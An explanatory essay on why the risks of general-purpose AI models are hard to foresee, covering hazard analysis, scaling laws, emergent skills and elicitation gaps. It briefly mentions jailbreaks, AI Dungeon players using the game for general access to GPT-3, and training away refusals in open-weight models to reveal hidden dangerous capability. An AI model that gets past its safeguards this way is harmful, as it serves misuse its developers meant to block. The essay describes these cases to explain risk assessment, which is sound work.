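# Why the Risks of General-Purpose AI Are Hard to Foresee, and What Red-Teaming and External Audits Can Find

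## What general-purpose models are and what foreseeing a risk requires

A general-purpose AI model is software trained on broad data, and people can use it for many tasks its developer did not choose in advance. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example, since the same model can draft letters, write computer code and explain the results of a blood test. A model can be general-purpose even if its subject is narrow, as long as it can do a broad range of tasks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) treats a model confined to biology as general-purpose if it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and draw up treatment plans.

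Makers of aircraft and medical devices are expected to work out beforehand how their products could hurt someone. This is much harder to do for a general-purpose model, partly because of how developers make one.

### From training data to finished product

Developers train a general-purpose model on examples rather than programming it task by task. They start with a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units whose connections each have a numerical strength called a weight. In the first stage, called pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of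 specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

The second stage, post-training, adapts the base model for use. Developers may train it further on selected examples, such as a large set of radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a check that the answer is correct. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

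No one specifies at any point in this process what the model will be able to do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Unlike an engineer who designs a valve and knows what it is for, the developer of a language model knows the architecture, the data and the training objective but has to find out the model's skills after training.

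People use models as part of a system, which combines one or more models with instructions, tools, filters and an interface. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. The builder of a system can write standing instructions, called a prompt, that the model receives along with the user's message. Filters can block harmful requests or answers. Software known as scaffolding can give the model a memory, a web browser and the means to carry out a plan over many steps. A company can build its product on another company's model, so a model that only answers questions in one system may send emails or run code in another.

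A capability is a task that a model can do with some prompt, set of tools or further training, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's capabilities.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Four more terms come from safety engineering, and an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient at a set rate, can illustrate them. A hazard is a source of possible harm. One hazard of these pumps is free flow, in which gravity pulls the drug into the patient because a valve has broken or someone has placed the pump far above the patient. Exposure means that the hazard can reach someone, such as a patient connected to the pump. A pump with the same broken valve in a storeroom exposes no one. Harm is the injury, such as an overdose of a sedative that stops the patient's breathing. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given who is exposed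 and what safeguards exist.

Some invented numbers make the difference plainer. Suppose free flow starts in 1 of every 10,000 tubing changes, that the tube is still attached to a patient in 1 of 10 such cases, and that half of those patients suffer an overdose. The likelihood of harm per tubing change is then

1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/200,000.

The manufacturer has a good deal of control over the first factor. The second depends mostly on what nurses do, and the third on the drug and the patient. A hospital that trains its nurses to clamp the tube first lowers the risk without any change to the pump, and a ward that switches to a stronger drug raises it.

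Khlaaf complains that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. This confusion is a problem because someone who shows that a model can produce a dangerous output has found a hazard, but can't tell from the output alone how large a risk it poses.

### How engineers foresee risks when the purpose is fixed

In 2014 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, published *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, a guidance document for pump makers. It is a good example of the conventional method because an infusion pump has a single function.

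The manufacturer first states where the pump will be used, the route of delivery into the body, and which patients it is for. The FDA counts the patient, the user and the environment as parts of the pump system, so the analysis should include them from the start.

The next step is to list the ways a pump can fail. The FDA names four broad hazards for any pump: delivering the right drug incorrectly, delivering the wrong drug, contamination, and physical injury such as a burn or an electric shock. It then gives eight tables of more specific hazards and their possible causes, which range from kinked tubes and stuck keys to software buffer overflows and interference by children, pets, pests or vermin. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA advises each manufacturer to extend these lists for its own design and to consider predictable misuse as well as proper use.

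*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes systematic methods that engineers use to foresee risks. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies a set of guidewords to each intended function. For a drug pump's flow, "omission" means that no drug arrives, "commission" that drug arrives when nobody ordered it, "too much" that the patient gets an overdose, and "other than" that the wrong substance arrives. Fault tree analysis works back from a known hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis works forward from the failure of a part to its effect on the whole system.

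The engineers then estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, and add controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. A control might be an alarm, a duplicate sensor, or stricter development standards for a critical component. The FDA recommends a final trace that links every hazardous situation to at least one control and shows that each control works in the finished design.

All of this depends on the first step, because "too much" has a meaning only if someone has prescribed a rate. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that looking for deviations works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for analysts to specify what they are deviating from.

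For machines that move around in the world, engineers write down the first step as an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the system is supposed to work safely. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes this domain as a foundation for design and verification that experts traditionally define by hand early in development. Khlaaf gives the standard example of a self-driving car, whose safety on a highway in clear weather does not establish that it is safe on city streets or in a storm.

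The method can fail even for the products it suits best. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 US recalls from 2001 to 2017, all in the class reserved for products that could predictably cause serious health problems or death. Inaccurate dosing was an important source of the risk. This is an obvious hazard for a pump, yet pumps with that fault reached the market. The FDA reports that manufacturers sometimes recorded the cause of a problem as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these cases to correctable design faults. Since even pump makers don't have perfect foresight, AI developers shouldn't be held to that standard.

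### Which step fails when no use is fixed

Engineers who apply the same procedure to a language model would leave the line for intended use blank, or write something like "assisting people with tasks". They can still name some hazards. Khlaaf gives the example of a model whose outputs encode bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. For illustration, she rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

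But neither the likelihood of harm, such as 1 in 1,000, nor its severity can be given a definite value until someone says what the system is for. A biased sentence in a draft of a short story probably injures nobody, while the same bias in a tool that ranks job applicants may keep many people from getting a job. Estimation is therefore the step that fails most clearly. Listing hazards is also harder, because the list has no natural end. Khlaaf concludes that evaluating a general model's risk is "intractable" without a defined domain of operation, because the model has so many applications.

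She proposes assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. This approach seems right for a hospital that wants a model to sort incoming patients by urgency, because the hospital can say who the patients are, who reads the output and what counts as a mistake. It works less well for a public chatbot, where each user decides what to use it for as they type, or for a model that anyone can download and alter.

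*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply by the system-safety researcher Roel Dobbe to an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models instead. That is sensible advice for buyers who have a choice, but it doesn't address the general-purpose systems that almost a billion people already use, according to the report's 2026 edition.

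Even a little generality makes a component harder to analyse. One of McDermid and colleagues found this when advising on a flat electric motor for cars. A car maker might fit one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive the rear wheels only. Although the motor had a single function and only a handful of possible arrangements, analysing it for every layout was more complex than analysing one actual car.

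### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use "downstream safety" to mean assessing a system in its context of use. Their example is a humanoid robot that needs separate safety analyses for a care home and a factory, even though the hardware is identical. In the care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

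"Upstream safety" refers to work on the model itself, apart from any particular application. AI developers ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate a cyberattack or escape human control, and they look for answers mainly by testing. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, set capability thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

A safety engineer would not class these thresholds as hazards or failure modes. A model able to acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself might do great damage, generate pictures of cats, or search for signs of cancer. McDermid and colleagues hold that people can assess the benefit or risk only in context. They say the same of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In the evaluations they reviewed, jailbreaks succeeded in tens of percent of attempts,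 whereas safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations. Whether that gap is alarming depends on what a successful attacker can then do.

Downstream analysis also misses some risks. A hospital assessing its patient-sorting tool would not consider whether the underlying model could help a stranger design a pathogen. McDermid and colleagues note that a shipping regulator has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider dangers outside shipping. Such risks are no one's responsibility unless someone examines the model itself. McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of work, though they call this a research problem and it is not yet an established method. Upstream tests would identify general ways in which models go wrong, such as poor performance when conditions differ from the training data. Downstream engineers would turn these into concrete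 questions, such as whether a car trained on French roads will misread German signs.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) raises a second objection to upstream practice, which is that much AI safety work relies on failing to find problems at the end of development. An aircraft, it points out, is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and passing its test flights is only part of the case for its safety. The criticism is fair, and developers can act on some of it, for instance by changing training methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. But training decisions determine a model's skills far less precisely than a drawing determines the shape of a turbine blade, so developers' heavy reliance on testing is partly unavoidable.

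### The argument for incompleteness

The case that nobody can fully foresee the risks of a general-purpose model has three premises.

1. Nobody can reliably infer a model's skill at a specific task from what is known before training. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.)
2. Testing a finished model covers only part of what it can do, since testers can try only some of the possible prompts, tools and further training.
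3. Harm depends on circumstances outside the model, such as who uses it and what safeguards surround them, and the developer neither settles these nor knows them all.

Therefore a list of risks drawn up before release will be incomplete.

The first two premises concern the two ways to learn what a model can do, prediction and testing. If either were fully reliable, the other's failure would hardly matter. The third premise is independent of them, because a developer who knew all of a model's skills would still not know which of them would hurt whom. Anyone who wants to reject the conclusion therefore has to refute the third premise and at least one of the first two.

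Having a control for every risk on an incomplete list doesn't show that a product is safe. The listed risks may still be correct, and the unlisted ones may be small. Safety engineers have always assumed that people miss things. Gipiškis and colleagues published a long catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI and warned readers not to treat it as exhaustive. They defend it as a checklist, arguing that going through a list significantly lowers the chance of overlooking something.

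Practical guidance already allows for risks that developers can't foresee. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to identify "reasonably foreseeable" uses, misuses and abuses, which is much less demanding than identifying all of them. It also asks them to track important risks that nobody can yet measure and to have a procedure ready for responding to previously unknown risks.

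Developers and outsiders have several ways to find risks or check those already identified, and people often confuse three of them. A benchmark is a standardised test that scores models on a fixed set of tasks so that anyone can compare them. Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find hazards by trying to make a model or system fail or do harm. In an external audit, an independent party assesses a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria.

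## Why specific skills are hard to predict before a model is trained

Before training a large language model, developers can forecast fairly well how accurately it will predict text on average, but they have much more trouble forecasting whether it will be able to add three-digit numbers or find a security flaw in a program. Researchers have argued for years about how fundamental this difficulty is, and some think it comes largely from how people score tests.

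### Training loss and scaling laws

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to each correct token in the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, one that always gave it 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

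Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model and its training data. The equation that describes the fall is called a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in common notation is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of training tokens. No model's loss can fall below E, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training a range of smaller models. The two fractions shrink separately, so the loss of a model trained on too little data stays above E + B/D^β however many parameters its developer adds.

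The amount of computation needed for training, usually called compute, is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer splits a compute budget C between model size and data in the best way, the equation reduces to

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Suppose α and β are both 0.3. The exponent is then −0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the remaining gap above the floor by 10^−0.15, or about 0.71, a reduction of about 29%. The gains get smaller in absolute terms, but a developer can calculate them in advance, which helps when a training run is very expensive.

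Even this law is hard to estimate accurately. Lourie and colleagues note that the two most influential studies contradicted each other. One, in 2020, held that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, and as a result early language models had too little training data for their size. The other, in 2022, found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. In their own experiments, the researchers fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. The outcome depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how big a correction to make after each error. With 4 combinations of settings per model size they saw no law, with 64 they saw a clear but imprecise one, and they got an accurate one only with 256.

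### Predictable loss and surprising skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a large model's overall loss is predictable, but that nobody can predict its specific capabilities, inputs and outputs ahead of time. Particular skills often don't improve in step with loss, so a good forecast of loss isn't enough to predict them. The predictable loss encourages companies to invest in bigger models, even though it is hard to anticipate what those models will do once people use them.

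Three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes, is a clear example. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone who had seen only the small versions would have had only near-zero scores to extrapolate from.

Ganguli and colleagues found the same pattern in two other cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. A family of Google models that write computer programs improved very little as their size increased about a hundredfold, but between 68 and 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%. Current models do all of this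 easily, so the examples are useful now only for showing how abruptly performance can rise with size.

Ganguli and colleagues compare the puzzle to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. Any one skill concerns a tiny part of the text on which developers measure loss. Suppose that sums make up one token in every 100,000, and that a model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.1 because it has learned to add. Its overall loss then falls by 0.000029, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful skills could arrive in the same way, absent from the small models that researchers had studied but present in the large one a company releases.

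### The objection about scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues objected that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting debate between advocates of "emergence", who hold that a model abruptly gains a skill at a particular scale, and sceptics, who call the jumps a mirage produced by this kind of scoring.

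The objection rests on simple arithmetic. If an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with the same probability, and its errors are independent, then the probability that the whole answer is right is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Tokens right, on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 of 10 | 11% |
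| 0.95 | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |

The middle column climbs steadily. The last one stays near zero and then shoots up, although both describe the same models.

The same calculation works roughly for GPT-3's sums. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. These accuracies rise fairly steadily when plotted against model size on a logarithmic scale. The calculation is crude, since some answers have four digits and a mistake in carrying can spoil two digits. But it suggests that much of the jump in scores came from marking an answer wrong if any digit was wrong.

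The objection explains well what happens inside many models, but it is less reassuring about risk, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong character may not run, and one wrong digit makes a drug dose wrong. If one model produces a working program 0.1% of the time and the next does so 60% of the time, the jump is real for the user, however accuracy on individual tokens changed.

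An abrupt jump can still be predictable. Someone who knows the per-token accuracy of small models, how fast it is rising, and how long a correct answer is could estimate where the jump will come. One way to test this is to ask a forecaster to estimate the large model's score based on the small models, without seeing the actual score.

How well that would work depends on how accurate the smooth forecast is. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.90, give or take 0.05, the model's score on answers that need ten correct tokens could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Small errors in the forecast matter even more for longer answers. If 100 tokens must all be right, a per-token accuracy of 0.95 gives a score of 0.6%, and 0.99 gives 37%. A forecaster also has to pick the right quantity to track before the jump happens. Afterwards it is usually possible to find some measure that had been improving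 smoothly, but measures may also improve smoothly on tasks where the score never jumps.

### The part played by chance

Zhao and colleagues think that both sides have overlooked the role of chance. Training involves random choices, chiefly the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so two runs can have the same design and data but different seeds. Researchers who study scaling usually train only one model at each size, so they can't tell how much the seed matters.

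Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums well and others failing. As size increased, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see a jump too, but with different seeds, the same experiment could show scores rising with size in a nearly straight line.

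This partly answers Schaeffer and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two clusters, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Their results also count against the idea that a skill appears at one fixed size. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, while the typical run began to succeed only at larger sizes. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one.) Training many small models could therefore show that models can learn a skill before most of them do.

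Zhao and colleagues then tried something closer to a real language model. Training one from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, then retrained the models on that mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A model from the same family, three times the size, did so consistently at 10%. Chance mainly determined whether a model learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a much simpler skill than medicine or law.

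In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when a skill appears. They studied Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size with different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. They counted the skill as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

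At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned the task, but at smaller sizes, models trained from some random seeds never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

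The jump coincided with a change in attention. Before it, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the earlier occurrence to copy from. To test whether this change caused the jump, the researchers took the last version of the model saved before the jump and gave up to 16 of its heads the attention patterns from after it. Most of the missing performance appeared immediately, so the earlier version had evidently learned nearly everything else it needed for the task. This helps explain how a skill can appear suddenly while the overall loss curve stays smooth.

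All of these models are small, and the largest has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Both teams also found that success became more reliable as models grew, so luck probably has little effect on whether a large model learns to copy a sequence. Luck may matter more for skills at the limit of what a large model can learn, but neither experiment tests this, and developers who can afford only one full-size run can't repeat it to check.

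### How well researchers can forecast benchmark scores

Attempts to extend scaling laws from loss to particular tasks have had mixed results. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks performance gets worse as models grow, and on others it falls and then recovers.

They also describe a more encouraging pattern. Models with the same pretraining data and equal loss tend to have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size or design. A developer can use this to compare two designs cheaply, but not to predict what a model will be able to do at a level of loss that no earlier model has reached. That case matters most for unforeseen risks.

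Two methods from 2026 do better than simple extrapolation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training. They gathered results for about 5,000 model versions and evaluated about 2,000 more, covering six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at every level of compute. For a model pretrained with 10^24 arithmetic operations, the curves give an attainable score of 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

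To test the method, the researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. The share of scores under the curve differed from its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On four of the six benchmarks, the difference was at most 2 points. On hard mathematics, newer models scored above the curve more often than expected because the score attainable with the same compute kept rising.

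These errors measure only how far the share of models under the curve was from the 98% target, not how far predicted scores were from the true ones. A curve drawn far too high would have 100% of the models beneath it and still miss the target by only 2 points. On a second measure, which also penalises a curve for being too high, the S-shaped curve beat the flat line by about a fifth. The researchers tested the method only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so it seems useful for planning a model of familiar size but is largely untested for one bigger than any before it.

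Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, start from the idea that a model may recognise the steps of a solution to a problem it can't yet solve. They feed the model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record, at each token, measurements such as how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. They combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting them to get 80 "proxy metrics", all from a single pass through the text.

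In their first experiment, they ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. They chose the best combination of metrics using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair. The rank correlation between predicted and actual order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, averaged 0.81. When they ranked the models by loss on ordinary web text instead, the correlation was 0.36. This experiment compared finished models, so it did not predict the results of training.

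The other two experiments do involve forecasting. In the first, the researchers used models of 4 million to 90 million parameters to judge which of 25 collections of training data would suit a billion-parameter model. They matched the quality of direct testing with roughly 10,000 times less compute. In the second, they predicted a model's later accuracy from early points in its training. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, their error was about half that of forecasts based on loss or compute.

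This progress weakens the claim that specific skills can't be predicted at all, but both methods require someone to name the skill first. Zhang and colleagues' method needs a benchmark with scores from many earlier models, and Patel and colleagues' method needs worked solutions to the task. Developers already worried about a particular skill, such as writing attack software, could prepare these, but not for a skill nobody has thought of. Some skills stay hidden even in a finished model until a user happens to ask for them.

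Post-training adds more uncertainty because it happens after developers measure pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

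Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect across reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to leading companies' closed models. If it does, even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out a large share of the improvement.

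### The change of pace in 2026

Loss itself then began to fall faster, with no sign of the change in its recent history. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published measurements of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that AI developers use loss as a common measure for safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the measurements for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

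From 2022 to early 2026, loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast as someone extending the earlier trend would have predicted. Because loss is an average of logarithms, it can be converted into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the newest model gave to the correct token. That probability had been growing by about 2% a year before the change and grew by about 17% a year after it.

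The data warrant some caution. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape could be an artefact of measurement, which the post describes as possible but unlikely.

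If the acceleration is real, it doesn't refute scaling laws, because a scaling law relates loss to model size and data, while this graph plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI used more compute or found better methods. Scaling laws do make the acceleration more surprising, because if compute grows by a constant factor each year and methods stay the same, the annual drop in loss should gradually shrink.

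In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the jump and criticises the METR analysis for leaving it out. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. According to this explanation, the company fixed the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing capacity that was already available. gw thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing than this one, but doesn't claim it is definitely true. It seems plausible, and it would make the jump much less mysterious. But if it is right, a forecaster in 2025 would have needed to know when one company's engineers would solve a problem that had held them up for two years, which can't be worked out from scaling laws.

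## Why a finished model's skills stay partly unknown

Once a model exists, its developer can test its skills instead of forecasting them. This works well for skills that someone has thought of. For other skills, the developer is not much better off than before training, because nobody can yet work out a full list of a model's skills from its billions of weights.

### Unlimited inputs

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

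If one in every 100,000 sensible prompts would reveal a particular skill, testers who try 10,000 prompts at random have about a 90% chance of missing it. If users send the released model 10 million prompts a day, about 100 will reveal the skill on the first day. Real testers don't choose prompts at random, and an expert who suspects a skill may find it at the first attempt, so the calculation is meant for skills that nobody suspects.

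Ganguli and colleagues call this property open-endedness, and they think that developers and users may be unaware of most of what a large model can do. They give the example of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, and so use it for general access to GPT-3. The further training had not removed the model's other skills. This complicates Khlaaf's proposal to assess each intended use separately, because a product with one stated use may still be able to do everything the underlying model can.

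They also tested language models on predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, a skill no one had set out to give a model. They think language models should never do this, and chose it because the potential for harm is so plain. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and included each person's risk score from COMPAS, an algorithm that uses 137 features, not including race, to estimate whether someone will reoffend within two years. The researchers gave models of increasing size a few examples from the data and short descriptions of the defendants, written both with and without race.

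Accuracy rose with size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, and mentioning race made no significant difference to this. It did affect who suffered from the errors. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted that they would 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model the ratio was 1.5 without race in the description and 2.21 with it. (The language model made fewer of these errors overall. With race included, it wrongly flagged 30% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, while COMPAS flagged 45%.)

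A model trained to predict text came within three percentage points of the accuracy of a tool built for the job, and anyone with access to the model could have discovered this before its developer did. Its accuracy of 63% is still unimpressive, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that datasets like this one contain many measurement errors. The bias began to grow only at about 12 billion parameters, so tests on smaller versions would have missed it.

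The models had also seen a few examples in the prompt and might have done worse without them. Whether a model appears to have a skill depends partly on how someone prompts it.

### The elicitation gap

Let s(m) be a model's success rate on a task when someone uses method m, meaning a particular choice of prompt, tools, computing budget and further training. Testers measure s for the method they happened to use. What the model can do depends on the best method available, so the gap between the two is

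elicitation gap = max s(m) − s(testers' method).

The best available method of drawing out a model's skill would score at least as high as the testers' method, since theirs is one of the available methods. A test score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do (apart from sampling error), and a low score doesn't establish that the skill is absent. The highest achievable score can also rise after release, when someone invents a better method, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

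Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can open a gap between the capability it shows and the capability it would show without the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates the "effective" dangerous capability of models whose weights anyone can download. It multiplies the share of dangerous questions a model answers by its score on harmless questions, which stands in for dangerous knowledge. If a hypothetical model answers 5% of the dangerous questions and scores 80% on the harmless ones, its effective capability is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If someone then trains away the refusals so that it answers 95%, the figure rises to 0.76, although the model has learned nothing new.

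This gap widened as the models got bigger in both families the study tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Some of the widening may come from multiplying willingness by knowledge, because if removing the safeguards raises willingness by the same amount in every model, the gap is proportional to knowledge. The gap is still a practical worry, since a bigger model has more knowledge that its refusals can hide.

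Extra elicitation doesn't always help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two ways to improve GPT-4o's judgments of which answers to questions were correct. The first trained it on 72 records of how the study's two top performers had researched questions. The second had a model break answers into individual facts and check them by web search. Neither did better than asking directly. This is some evidence that the gap between measured and actual skill is small, but only for the methods tried.

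A case from July 2026 better illustrates how much effort elicitation can take. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using its model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model needed about 60 hours for this. The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. According to Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*, the attack on a seven-round version was 200 to 1,000 times faster than any from earlier human research. Neither attack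 affects a system in use.

Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens and that one of its prompts included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". A tester with $100 and an afternoon would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do original research in cryptography. According to the Human Progress story, earlier tests had suggested that language models couldn't match people in this field. This evidence shows that drawing out the skill took a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how much a brief test would miss, because it doesn't separate the effect of money and persistence from the effect of a stronger model.

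### Skills that developers found by testing in 2026

OpenAI tests its unreleased models on open research problems. In a statement that Human Progress reposted, the company says this is how it found a disproof, announced in May, of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, presents results on ten long-standing problems. Finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens, which Willison takes to be the price per problem. He notes that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success, so readers can't tell whether the model solves nearly every problem it attempts or only one in a hundred.

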